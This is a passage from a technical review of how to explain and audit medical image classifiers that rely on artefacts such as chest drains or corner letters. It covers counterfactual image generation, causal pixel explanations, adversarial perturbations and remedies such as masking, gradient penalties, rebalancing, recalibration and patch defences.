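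ReX normally returns only one explanation when there are several, which may be its most serious practical limit for finding artefacts. If that explanation is the lesion, a hospital can check for others by hiding the whole lesion and running the classifier again. If the diagnosis stays the same, either something outside the lesion is also enough to produce it, or the replacement pixels are causing the classifier to detect disease.

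## Counterfactual images that change the prediction

A counterfactual image is a slightly altered version of a scan that the classifier assigns to a different class. The alteration can add content to the scan, whereas hiding parts of it only removes content. The difference between the two images was therefore enough to change the predicted diagnosis.

### The nearest image with a different class

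For an image x, a classifier f and a chosen new class y′, the search is

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here d is the distance between the two images, such as the Euclidean length of their difference. The counterfactual search fixes the new class and looks for the smallest change that produces it. An adversarial attack solves nearly the same problem, but it limits the size of the change and maximizes the classifier's error.

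If the classifier is roughly linear near x, the shortest change that brings the logit from z to a threshold of 0 alters each pixel in proportion to its gradient:

δᵢ = −z × gᵢ / Σ gⱼ²

In the earlier example of a 224 by 224 image, the gradients were about 0.10 inside the diagnostic region and 0.02 outside it. If the logit is 3.0, the shortest change that flips the prediction alters each inside pixel by 1.1 grey levels and each outside pixel by 0.2. If only outside pixels can change, each must change by 0.85 grey levels. Both changes are invisible, so the nearest image with a different class would look identical to the original, and a doctor would learn nothing from it.

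Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, and look for the difference in what the changes mean. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which common methods for producing the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their results can differ. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two do differ formally, in their relation to the true label and in how strictly they must stay close to the original input.

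If someone erases a chest drain from an image and the classifier switches to "no pneumothorax", the new prediction is wrong, as it would be after an adversarial attack, because the air is still there and the true label hasn't changed. If the edit removes the air instead, the same prediction is right. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls an image a true counterfactual if it changes the prediction by altering a causal feature, and a false counterfactual if it does so by altering a confounding feature. By this definition, the image without the drain would be a false counterfactual, and it is the edit that shows the classifier was using the drain as a shortcut.

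Weng and colleagues also require a counterfactual image to look like a real image and to keep the content unrelated to the change, whereas an adversarial example only has to change the output.

### Images made by a generator

Researchers usually keep altered images realistic by generating them with a network separate from the classifier. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. With a diffusion model, the classifier's gradient steers each step of noise removal towards the new class, and another term keeps the result similar to the original.

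In *DeCoDEx*, Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried this on a classifier with a known shortcut. They placed a black dot in the centre of 90% of the chest X-rays with fluid around the lungs and 10% of the healthy ones. The trained classifier detected 97% of the patients with fluid when the dot was present and 2.2% when it was not. Ordinary guided diffusion changed the predicted class in 90% of images, but left the dot unchanged in only 26%. To make a healthy patient look ill to the classifier, for example, it added a dot. With real support devices, for which the classifier had learned a much weaker shortcut, it changed the prediction in 97% of images and left the device status unchanged in 76%.

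These edits revealed what the classifier used, but Fathi and colleagues wanted images that show the disease, so they added a network that detects the artefact and steers the generator away from altering it. The dot then stayed the same in 98% of images, yet every prediction still changed. This is hard to reconcile with the classifier's behaviour on real images, where it correctly recognised only 8% of healthy patients who had a dot. Removing the fluid and leaving the dot should therefore rarely have produced a "healthy" prediction. Something else in the edited images probably changed the prediction. Fathi and colleagues mention minor changes throughout their images as a limitation, and some of these may have acted like an adversarial perturbation.

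Weng and colleagues traced most of their generator's failures to a similar problem. The classifier that guides the generator can change its prediction before the image has changed convincingly, and the guidance then stops.

Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, criticise classifier-guided generators for depending on the same biased classifiers they are meant to correct. Their own generator follows written descriptions instead, such as a chest X-ray "without medical devices". Working without the classifier is an advantage for producing pictures of a disease. But the dependence is useful for explaining a particular classifier, because an edit made without that classifier shows nothing about it until someone runs it on the edited image.

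Generators that follow text prompts can also add abnormalities the prompt doesn't mention. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used text prompts to add diseases to chest X-rays, and two radiology readers examined 800 of the resulting images. They judged 93% realistic, although the study included no real X-rays for comparison. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images prompted to show fluid in the lungs, which is medically reasonable because heart failure often causes both. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other conditions, including a hernia or a lung mass.

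This affects what the edited images can show about a classifier. Cooke and colleagues ran four existing chest X-ray models on the images and found that adding one disease raised the scores for others. They interpret this as shortcut learning, but if the generator enlarges the heart whenever it draws a mass, a higher score for an enlarged heart may be correct. Two of the models tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever disease the prompt named. These models may have learned a shortcut or responded to something the generator leaves in all its images. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their images may contain changes too subtle for human readers to see.

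Even a good counterfactual image does not show which of its changes affected the prediction. White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) found in *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* that the areas where a generated image differs most from the original vary widely in relevance to the prediction and may not include every important area. Their method therefore copies segments of the generated healthy image into the original in different combinations, runs the classifier on each result and fits an equation that estimates each segment's effect. In their chest X-ray example, they used only the lungs from the generated image and kept the rest of the original. This limits side effects, but the comparison cannot reveal the effect of a corner label, because the label is the same in both images.

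### Removing the disease and keeping the drain

In targeted editing, the researcher changes one named feature, holds the others fixed and runs the classifier again. Erasing the drain while keeping the pneumothorax tests whether the classifier still predicts pneumothorax without the drain. Erasing the pneumothorax instead tests whether the rest of the image, including the drain, is enough for that prediction. Unlike the sufficient pixel set test, this does not require a blank background.

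Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) carried out the second test in *RadEdit*. An editing program given only a text prompt to remove the pneumothorax could also remove the drain, because the two usually occur together in the generator's training data. They therefore used two masks. The prompt "No acute cardiopulmonary process" steered the diffusion model inside the edit mask, which covered the pneumothorax. After every step, the program restored the original content inside the keep mask, which covered the drain. The model could slightly adjust the area outside both masks to avoid a visible seam.

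They obtained 628 usable X-rays with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with 16 real ones in the test set. A similar experiment removed the signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 X-rays and left everything outside the boxes marking those signs unchanged. In that experiment's training data, the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different sources, so letters and other traces of the source predicted the label.

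| Edit | Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | Trained on biased data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| | Also trained to outline pneumothorax and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19 signs removed, surroundings kept | Trained on two sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| | Trained on one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

Every edited image should have been negative. The biased pneumothorax classifier still predicted the disease in 82% of them, and the biased COVID-19 classifier in more than 94%. The other two classifiers serve as controls, because they should also have predicted the disease if the edits had left it visible. The better pneumothorax classifier did so in 18% of images, either because it still relied somewhat on drains or because some edits were incomplete. Incomplete edits could hardly explain the whole difference between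 the two pneumothorax classifiers.

The COVID-19 experiment is particularly relevant to artefacts outside the diagnostic region, because the edits left the surroundings almost unchanged and the surroundings were nearly always enough for a positive result. The classifier could have used the letters, the framing of the chest or the image processing, and the experiment does not show which. Telling them apart would require editing each one in turn.

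There is less evidence from the opposite test, which removes a real device but keeps the disease. Weng and colleagues removed drains and pacemakers but measured changes in average confidence, not how many diagnoses changed. Kumar and colleagues removed devices and checked the results with a classifier that recognises both devices and diseases, but they did not report how often its diagnoses changed. The best counts of changed predictions for single artefacts come from studies that added the artefact artificially. For example, Zhang and colleagues added a corner marker to retinal photographs, which changed up to 76.8% of grades.

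In September 2026, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, counted changed predictions for a feature that has no outline to mask: the direction of the X-ray beam, which alters the whole picture. Their generator works in three steps:

1. It infers the noise pattern from which it would have drawn this particular image, given the patient's recorded sex, age, disease status and beam direction.
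2. It changes one of these attributes.
3. It draws the image again from the same noise, which should preserve the patient's anatomy.

Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs, using training data with increasingly strong links between beam direction and disease. Changing only the beam direction altered 11% of predictions when the training data contained no link and 47% when the link was strongest. In a related experiment on retraining, the rate for the strongest link was 59%. The classifiers' AUCs on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would have done little to reveal their reliance on beam direction.

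The 11% may partly reflect side effects of the edits. In a separate evaluation of the generator, another network's prediction matched the original disease label in only 73% of images after a change of direction, although some of the mismatch must be the network's own error. Such side effects would not explain why the rate rose with the strength of the link. Xing and colleagues also trained the generator to add and remove devices. A device classifier's output matched the requested result in 73% of cases, but their main experiments did not test whether removing a device changed a diagnosis.

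### Pixel values borrowed from causal explanations

In September 2026, Kelly and colleagues, at King's College London and University College London, proposed a method that needs no generator. They object that a generated counterfactual explains one opaque model by means of another, so a user cannot tell whether a change reflects the classifier or the generator. Their method takes an image that the classifier considers healthy and alters it with pixel values from diseased images:

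1. **Prepare.** Use ReX to find a sufficient pixel set or a complete explanation for every training image that the classifier labels as diseased, and store the results.
2. **Match.** Find the diseased image closest to the new image by Euclidean distance.
3. **Collect values.** Take the brightness or colour values of the pixels in that image's explanation, remove duplicates and sort them.
4. **Choose a place.** Use the central point of the matched image's explanation, or a location chosen by the user.
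5. **Alter.** Place a small rectangle there and move each pixel inside it one step towards the nearest value in the list. Run the classifier. If the class has not changed, take larger steps until the image reaches a distance limit, then start again with a larger rectangle.
6. **Smooth.** Once the class changes, adjust the edges of the altered area to follow the shapes in the image.

The method always gives the same result for the same image, and returns nothing if no combination of rectangle and values changes the prediction. The published algorithm applies smoothing after the last run of the classifier, so smoothing could in principle undo the change in prediction, though the evaluation would count such an image as a failure.

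The method copies only pixel values, not a tumour's shape or texture, so a successful edit may be little more than a patch of unusual brightness. Kelly and colleagues describe every change as traceable to causal evidence, but a value from a sufficient set in one scan does not necessarily cause the diagnosis in another. A useful control would insert values from pixels outside the explanations in the same place. If these changed as many diagnoses, the causal explanations would be contributing little.

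They tested the method on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 skin photographs, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly. An edit succeeded if it changed the predicted class and stayed within a given distance of the original image. One of their distance measures, LPIPS, compares two images by a neural network's internal features and matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. Another was 1 minus structural similarity. Identical images score 0 on both.

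Complete explanations worked best at short distances. On brain scans, they changed 85% of predictions within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and the same share within a structural distance of 0.20. On skin photographs, they changed 67% within distances of 0.48 and 0.21. The method was compared with three alternatives:

- GANterfactual, a GAN, changed most brain predictions, but the images differed greatly from the originals. By the two pixel-based measures, none was within even the largest permitted distance, which 99% of pairs of images in the collection would meet.
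- MoPaDi, a diffusion model, also changed predictions but usually needed larger alterations.
- Naive pasting inserted the explanation from the closest diseased image directly. In some skin photographs, it replaced the whole lesion.

On skin photographs, all three overtook the new method once larger changes were allowed. The comparison also favours a method that stops at the first successful change, since neither generator searches for the smallest change. The generators also had little training data, with brain scans from 110 patients and 1,250 skin photographs. The GAN's outputs closely resembled one another, a common sign of poor training, so a better-trained generator might have produced images closer to the originals.

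The new method depends on its reference images in a different way. If few of them show a certain kind of tumour, the available values may not include those the classifier needs. Kelly and colleagues expect this dependence to be less restrictive than a generator's, because the method does not have to learn how whole images look.

For studying artefacts, the method's most useful feature is that users can choose where to edit. They could restrict the edit to a corner of the scan and see whether the diagnosis changes while the brain stays the same. Kelly and colleagues describe this option but report no test of edits outside the anatomy. In their experiments, they placed each edit where the matched image's explanation lay. Blake and colleagues found that the explanation was on an eyeball for some scans of this kind. The edit would then land at the same position in the new scan, but Kelly and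 colleagues do not count such cases. They also tested only changes from healthy to diseased, so their results do not show how well the method would remove an artefact that had caused a false alarm.

### Attacks on the causal pixels of object detectors

If a causal pixel set contains what a model uses, changing those pixels should be an efficient way to change its output. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, December 2025) tested this on object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and name it. The tests used everyday photographs and a version of ReX that finds pixels sufficient for a detection.

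In 62% of cases, the set extended beyond the detector's box. A single blur, shift or other simple change to the set's pixels inside the box removed 7.8% of detections by YOLO, a widely used detector. Changing the set's pixels outside the box removed 3.3%, but the successful changes covered about a third of the area. For a transformer-based detector, the rates were only 0.10% and 0.07%. In one photograph, blurring a few pixels outside the box removed the detection of a cake, although the detector's confidence in it had been only 0.27.

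The researchers then took three existing attacks and allowed them to change only the pixels in the causal set. For one attack, the average share of pixel values changed fell from 98.7% to 7.2%. The rates at which the attacks removed a YOLO detection were:

| Attack | Any pixel may change | Only causal pixels may change |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 27.7% | 24.0% |
| Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack | 17.7% | 11.2% |
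| Sparse-RS | 76.9% | 64.1% |

They also tried to change the name of an object and to add a false detection. Across all three goals, the restriction lowered the success rate in seven of nine comparisons.

The attacks change fewer pixels partly because they are confined to small sets. It is more informative that they kept most of their success. The sets evidently contain pixels that matter to the detector, but not everything an attack can exploit. Navaratnarajah and colleagues point out that an object may have several sufficient sets, and their tool attacks only one. Restricting the same attacks to random sets of equal size, or to equally large areas near the object, would show how much the causal selection adds.

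ReX's pixel ranking does not seem essential, since the researchers' own attack worked slightly better when they extracted the sets from a ranking by DRISE, a version of RISE for detectors. The study also provides little direct evidence about medical artefacts, because a detector's box is not a diagnostic region and the pixels just outside it may show legitimate context.

### How realistic the image should be

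Kelly and colleagues argue that someone auditing a classifier does not need a medically plausible image. If a small patch that looks like no known disease changes the prediction from "healthy" to "tumour", the auditor has found a fault, and a generator that replaced the patch with a convincing tumour would have hidden that fault. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (Murtaza, 2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that methods that look for the smallest change produce implausible images, whereas a doctor wants to compare the scan with what it should look like.

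An auditor can use an unrealistic counterfactual image to establish that a classifier has a fault, but learns little from it about how often the fault will matter. Almost any classifier can be fooled by some faint pattern that a hospital may never encounter by accident. The classifier may also be reacting to a strange patch because it is unfamiliar, as it may with a grey square in an occlusion test. Requiring realistic images has drawbacks too, because an image restricted to what a generator has learned as normal cannot reveal that the classifier responds to something abnormal. An image that looks real to a radiologist may also contain invisible changes that move the logit.

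"Realistic" can also mean that the image could have come from this patient, which is a stricter condition than looking like an X-ray. Xing and colleagues give an example where meeting this condition conflicts with testing what the classifier uses. Patients with a lot of fluid around the lungs are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down. Without the fluid, the patient would probably have stood up, so a generator that shows how their X-ray would have looked may have to change the beam direction too. But an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier uses the fluid or the direction has to keep the direction fixed, even if the resulting combination is unusual in practice.

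A corner letter presents less of a conflict because hospitals produce X-rays both with and without one, and adding or erasing it doesn't change the patient's anatomy. Drains are harder. An X-ray with a large pneumothorax and no drain is realistic before treatment, but the same patient's lung would often look different after treatment. Removing only the drain from an image lets an auditor test how it affects the classifier's prediction, but doesn't show what the patient's lung looked like before treatment.

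## Whether removing the explained cause makes classifiers more robust

If a classifier makes mistakes because it relies on a drain or a corner letter, reducing that reliance should reduce the mistakes, so a remedy can also test the explanation. This requires testing the classifier on images in which the artefact no longer accompanies the disease, to see whether it makes fewer mistakes, and on ordinary images, to see whether it has lost accuracy. An improvement is strong evidence for the explanation only if the remedy changed little else. Many remedies also give the network extra labels or simplify its task, which can raise accuracy even if the artefact never mattered.

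### Cropping and masking

The most direct remedy is to mask everything outside the diagnostic region, both in training and in use. If the mask is correct and the software applies it before intensity scaling, no pixel outside the region can affect the logit.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared another remedy with masking in *Learning Causal Alignment for Reliable Disease Diagnosis*. They drew a small symbol in the top-left corner of CT images of lung nodules and of mammograms. Every malignant case in the training images had a plus sign and every benign case had a minus sign, but the symbols in the test images were random. An ordinary network classified 53.5% of the lung images and 59.2% of the breast images correctly, compared with 78.9% and 72.6% for a network given only the area marked by radiologists.

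Removing the symbol may not account for the whole gain. Masking also removed the need to find a small nodule, which is hard to learn from the lung task's 731 training images. Training an ordinary network on images without symbols would separate the two effects.

Masking can remove useful context. In Mahbod and colleagues' skin photographs, blackening the area around the lesion lowered the AUC, while cropping with a margin of skin did not. Sourget and colleagues tested chest X-ray networks on images from a second hospital. For four of five conditions, networks trained only on the box around the lungs did worse than networks trained on full X-rays, although the comparison would have been fairer if the test images had been cropped too.

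Cropping also cannot remove a drain that crosses the lung, and it needs a mask for every new patient. The program that draws the mask can make errors because of artefacts, as the retinal grading system did when it counted a corner marker as part of the retina.

### Penalties for evidence outside the mask

Other methods need masks only during training. The oldest adds a penalty on the gradient outside the diagnostic region:

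loss = ordinary loss + λ‖M ⊙ ∇f(x)‖²

M is 0 inside the region and 1 outside it, ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* that the gradient is a poor training signal because a tiny change to the image can change it completely. The penalty also misses any cue whose effect has levelled off, because the gradient is then zero, as with the corner letter in the integrated gradients example.

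Ghitu and colleagues instead penalise the largest gradient that any small change ξ to the outside pixels can produce:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × max ‖M ⊙ ∇f(x + M ⊙ ξ)‖, with ‖ξ‖ less than ε

In the letter example, a search that reaches brightness values below 1, where the output still rises, makes the penalty positive. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a real network, so they approximate it by random sampling, by a gradient search like that of an adversarial attack, or by calculating an upper bound. On skin photographs, the accuracies were:

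| Training | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| Older gradient penalty | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| New penalty, random sampling | 87.3% | 78.2% |
| New penalty, gradient search | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| New penalty, upper bound | 85.4% | 71.5% |

The older penalty raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by more than nine percentage points. The new versions raised both, so improving the worst group does not have to lower the average. The ranking among the new versions is less certain, because the upper-bound version's worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points across runs.

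Liu and colleagues penalise counterfactual changes instead of gradients. For each training image x, they search for a nearby image x* that the classifier assigns to the other class. They then add the penalty λ‖M ⊙ (x* − x)‖₁ to the loss, where the norm measures the total size of the changes outside the mask. The penalty is large if the easiest way to change a diagnosis is to alter the corner symbol. The method needs a lot of computation because x* shifts whenever the network's weights change, and training has to account for this shift.

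| Training | Lung images | Breast images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.5% | 59.2% |
| Counterfactual penalty | 70.1% | 63.3% |
| Counterfactual penalty and lesion descriptions | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| Input limited to the marked area | 78.9% | 72.6% |

The version in the third row also learned from radiologists' descriptions of each lesion, such as whether its edge was spiky. It recovered about three quarters of the gain from masking on lung images and half on breast images. The maps improved more than the diagnoses. On breast images, the share of the Grad-CAM highlight inside the marked area rose from 14% to 80%. A map that has moved onto the lesion therefore does not reliably indicate how much accuracy a remedy has recovered. All these tests used images with random symbols, so they did not measure whether the penalty reduces accuracy on images without symbols.

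### Remedies for a known shortcut

Developers who know the shortcut and have labels for it do not need masks. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, February 2026) compared several methods that use such labels. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the shortcut, and 95% of the training X-rays fitted a pattern that linked sex to disease.

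The simplest remedy, rebalancing, shows the network the rare combinations of sex and disease more often. An adversarial method trains a second classifier to recognise sex from the network's internal representation, while the network learns to make this impossible. The remaining methods split the representation into one part for disease and another for sex, then penalise statistical dependence between them. They measure this dependence by distance correlation or mutual information, both of which are zero only for independent quantities. The AUCs for fluid were:

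| Training | Original test set | No link between sex and fluid | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial removal of sex | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Breaking the link in the training data therefore removed most of the failure, as the shortcut explanation predicts. It also improved results on the original test set, but that set lacked the strong link in the training data. Müller and Berens did not test on images with that strong link, where the shortcut would help an ordinary network.

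Rebalancing worked without removing all the information about sex. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could recognise sex from the disease part of the representation with 67% accuracy, compared with 85% after ordinary training and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. The two remedies had nearly the same AUC under the reversed link, so the remaining information did little harm. In retinal scans, where the shortcut was an artificial filter applied to the whole image, removing the remaining information about the filter helped. With the link reversed, the AUC was 0.74 after ordinary training, 0.90 after rebalancing and 0.98 after rebalancing with distance correlation.

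Simple methods also did well in a test with real devices. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) detected pneumothorax with BiomedCLIP, a pretrained medical network whose weights were left unchanged. A small extra network was trained to give similar representations to X-rays that share a patient and a diagnosis but differ in whether a support device is visible. This raised worst-group accuracy from 35.6% to 73.0%. Giving more weight to rare combinations of device and disease was enough to raise it to 71.0%.

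The same reweighting reduced average accuracy more on skin photographs, where the shortcut was a ruler. Average accuracy fell from 98.2% to 74.8%, while worst-group accuracy rose from 0% to 58.6%. Much of the drop is probably because cancer is rare in the collection, so a classifier can achieve high accuracy by calling nearly every lesion benign. The AUC fell only from 0.863 to 0.835.

### Recalibrating for chest drains

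Kina and Petersen corrected the scores after training, without changing the network. The correction removes the different starting probabilities of disease that the classifier has learned for patients with and without drains. If a proportion π of a group's training patients had the disease, the following formula converts a calibrated score r to what it would be if half of them had it:

r′ = (r/π) / (r/π + (1 − r)/(1 − π))

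With π = 0.75 for patients with drains, a score of 0.75 becomes 0.5. With π = 0.25 for the others, a score of 0.25 also becomes 0.5. On the logit scale, the correction subtracts 1.1 from one group and adds 1.1 to the other, which cancels the drain's contribution of 2.2. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group, with extra weight on the rarer diagnosis. The AUCs before and after were:

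| Classifier | Only sick patients have drains | Only healthy patients have drains |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.226 → 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 → 0.757 | 0.568 → 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 → 0.730 | 0.642 → 0.893 |

This is unusually clean evidence for the drain explanation, because the correction changes only how scores compare between patients with and without drains. The DenseNet ended with the same AUC on both test sets, which suggests that the drain no longer affected the ranking. The correction seems to have gone too far for the two foundation models. They did better when only healthy patients had drains, so a drain now counted against the diagnosis.

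Recalibration makes the classifier less accurate for patients who fit the usual pattern. Kina and Petersen write that it raised both of the DenseNet's AUCs to 0.73, but the first actually fell, from 0.995. Overall performance would probably fall too in a hospital where drains accompany disease as they did in training. The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Because it applies one curve to all patients without drains, it normally does not change their ranking, and so does not improve it. These untreated patients are the ones for whom a missed pneumothorax is most dangerous.

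### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a remedy for perturbations, not for visible shortcuts. At each step, the program computes an attack on the current network and trains the network to classify the attacked images correctly:

minimise over the weights: the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A pattern that a small perturbation can reverse no longer lowers this loss, so the network is less likely to learn to use it. This is a drawback when the pattern is useful for diagnosis.

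Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tested adversarial training on chest X-rays, knee MRI and CT slices of the lungs. It greatly reduced the damage from attacks on X-rays. On the two smaller collections, MRI and CT, it also significantly lowered the AUC for unaltered images. The AUC fell less on the X-rays, which had 191,027 training images.

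They reduced the loss of accuracy by changing batch normalisation, a step that rescales each feature by its mean and spread over a group of images. Attacked and unaltered images have different statistics, so the researchers gave each kind its own normalisation and shared all other weights. The resulting networks had AUCs that did not differ significantly from those of ordinary networks, except that they were less accurate and less stable for pneumonia, which was rare in the data. The networks preserve accuracy when they use the normalisation for unaltered images, but the smoother response that resists attacks depends on the normalisation for attacked images. A hospital does not know which images someone has altered, so it may not get both benefits at once.

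Six radiologists also rated how well gradient maps pointed to the disease, from 0 to 5. For chest X-rays, the average was 0.57 for ordinary networks, 2.20 after adversarial training and 2.69 after adversarial training with separate normalisation. Adversarial training therefore moved the gradients towards the disease without using any masks.

On 22,433 X-rays from another hospital's collection, the network with separate normalisation did slightly worse than an ordinary one at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. Resistance to attack and better maps evidently do not guarantee that a network's performance will hold up at a different hospital.

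### Defences against patches

Adversarial training of this kind limits how much each pixel can change, so it does not cover a small patch that changes its pixels strongly. One defence against patches classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and takes a vote. A patch can affect only the strips that overlap it. Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide and a 19-pixel-wide strip starts at every pixel. A patch 22 pixels wide overlaps 22 + 19 − 1 = 40 of the 224 strips, or 18%. Each affected strip can switch its vote from the correct class to a wrong one, so the patch cannot change the result if the correct class leads by more than 36 percentage points. Patches in all four corners can affect up to twice as many strips, which raises the necessary lead to as much as 71 points.

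*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) adds a filter before the vote. The filter replaces each pixel with a typical value from its neighbourhood, so that small areas unlike their surroundings fade. On everyday photographs with a designed patch in each corner, each covering 1% of the image, the system was 46.3% accurate, compared with 31.2% for a similar system without the filter. On unaltered photographs, the two systems were 79.8% and 63.3% accurate, respectively. In the test with one patch, however, the filtered system's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 85.1%. The number of patches should not affect results on images without patches, unless the researchers adjusted the defence for each test.

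The medical evidence consists of two images. An ordinary vision transformer mistook a pacemaker on a chest X-ray for a lung mass in 74% of trials, and the filtered version did so in 36%. For a brain scan with an artefact that resembled small bleeds, the error rate fell from 85% to 58%. Khanal and colleagues do not report whether the filter hides real disease, such as a dense lung nodule, which is also a small bright area unlike its surroundings.

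### The argument from causal features to robustness

Many researchers hope that a single remedy will protect against both accidental artefacts and attacks. The argument runs as follows:

1. The signs of a disease are related to the disease in the same way in every hospital.
2. Shortcuts are not.
3. Training can produce a classifier that uses only the signs of disease.
4. Such a classifier therefore keeps working when the hospital changes.
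5. It also resists attacks, because an attacker can no longer use irrelevant pixels.

Causal transfer learning uses causal reasoning to carry a model from one setting to another. Its central assumption is that the signs of a disease stay the same across settings. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 82 studies of this approach and describes cases where the assumption fails. Tumours can look different on another scanner or in another population, and doctors may change the criteria for a diagnosis. Even if the signs stay the same, a disease can be more common in one hospital than another, in which case the classifier's probabilities need recalibrating.

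Shortcuts are sometimes stable across hospitals. Doctors in many hospitals treat a large pneumothorax with a drain, so a classifier that detects drains can pass a test in a second hospital, though it would still fail on untreated patients in both hospitals.

The argument about hospitals is weakest on whether training can isolate the signs of disease. According to Abdelsamea and colleagues, researchers have mostly not checked whether networks recover causal structure or only correlations that happen to be stable. Müller and Berens note that when a remedy removes one shortcut, a network can switch to another.

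### Adjusting for the hospital

One way to pursue this goal is to adjust for a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them occur together. The hospital is a confounder if it determines both the corner letter and how many of the patients are ill. Because the image reveals the hospital, an ordinary classifier in effect computes

P(disease | x) = Σ P(disease | x, h) × P(h | x), with the sum taken over the hospitals h

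The adjusted prediction weights the hospitals by their overall share of patients, whatever the image reveals:

Σ P(disease | x, h) × P(h)

Suppose an intensive care unit and an outpatient clinic supply equal numbers of X-rays. The letter appears on 90% of the unit's X-rays and 10% of the clinic's, and 60% of the unit's patients and 10% of the clinic's have the disease. Within each place, the letter is unrelated to the disease. If the letter is the only evidence, the ordinary prediction is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 with the letter and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15 without it. The adjusted prediction is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35 in both cases, so the letter no longer affects it. If the image also shows the lungs, their appearance still affects the adjusted prediction, because it changes the prediction within each place.

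The formula works only if someone has recorded every important confounder and each hospital has both sick and healthy patients with similar images. Müller and Berens mention a COVID-19 collection in which almost all the positive X-rays came from one source. Nearly everyone in that source is ill, so we can't use the data to estimate how much the lungs' appearance adds to the prediction. The formula also doesn't fit chest drains, which are a consequence of the disease and not a common cause. Rebalancing works better there because it breaks the link between drain and disease in the training data.

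Carloni (2025) reports in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* that a framework based on causality gave robust results on images from unfamiliar sources. The framework also separates disease features from source features, trains on comparisons between images and adds prior medical knowledge, so the results do not show how much of the robustness comes from causal adjustment.

### Fragile evidence inside the lesion

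A classifier that relies only on causal features can still be vulnerable to attacks, even if all the earlier premises are true. A change of hospital alters images through differences in scanners and staff, whereas an attacker chooses the most damaging change. For example, the disease itself might produce in the tissue the faint pattern described earlier, which is reliable only as an average over 10,000 pixels. The pattern would then be a causal sign inside the lesion and might look the same in every hospital, but an attacker could still reverse it by changing each pixel by one grey level.

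In the earlier linear example, a perturbation of one grey level could move the logit by up to 3.54 through pixels outside the region and 1.97 through pixels inside it. If training reduced all the outside gradients to a tenth, the outside limit would fall to 0.35 and the combined limit to 2.32. The perturbation could then no longer reverse a diagnosis with a logit of 3.0, but it could still reverse one with a logit of 1.5. A perturbation of two grey levels could reverse both. The inside gradients might also grow as the network came to rely more on the lesion.

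Ghitu and colleagues' upper-bound method supports the argument that removing the explained cause makes a classifier more robust, but only to changes outside the mask. If the gradient outside the mask stays small for every allowed change to those pixels, no allowed change to them can move the output far. The method does not limit how far changes inside the mask can move the output. Liu and colleagues' penalty has a similar gap, because it concerns where the nearest image with a different diagnosis differs from the original, not how much. A classifier could satisfy the penalty perfectly and still change its diagnosis after an invisible change to the lesion. Li and colleagues showed that changes confined to the lesion can be enough to change a prediction, although they did not test their attack on networks trained with such penalties.

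Testing the link properly requires measuring shortcut reliance and resistance to attack in the same classifiers. Kina and Petersen measured shortcut reliance but not resistance to attack, as did Müller and Berens. Khanal and colleagues studied both designed patches and a real pacemaker, but with networks trained on different data. Ghitu and colleagues came closest by calculating, for each of their networks, how much the gradients outside the mask could vary under small changes to those pixels. This is related to vulnerability, but it doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds.

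| Training | Synthetic skin shortcut: worst group | Synthetic skin shortcut: gradient variation | Skin photographs: worst group | Skin photographs: gradient variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.4% | 6,700 | 51.7% | 0.42 |
| Older gradient penalty | 68.3% | 5,800 | 63.0% | 0.0017 |
| New penalty, random sampling | 69.5% | 3,800 | 78.2% | 1.4 |
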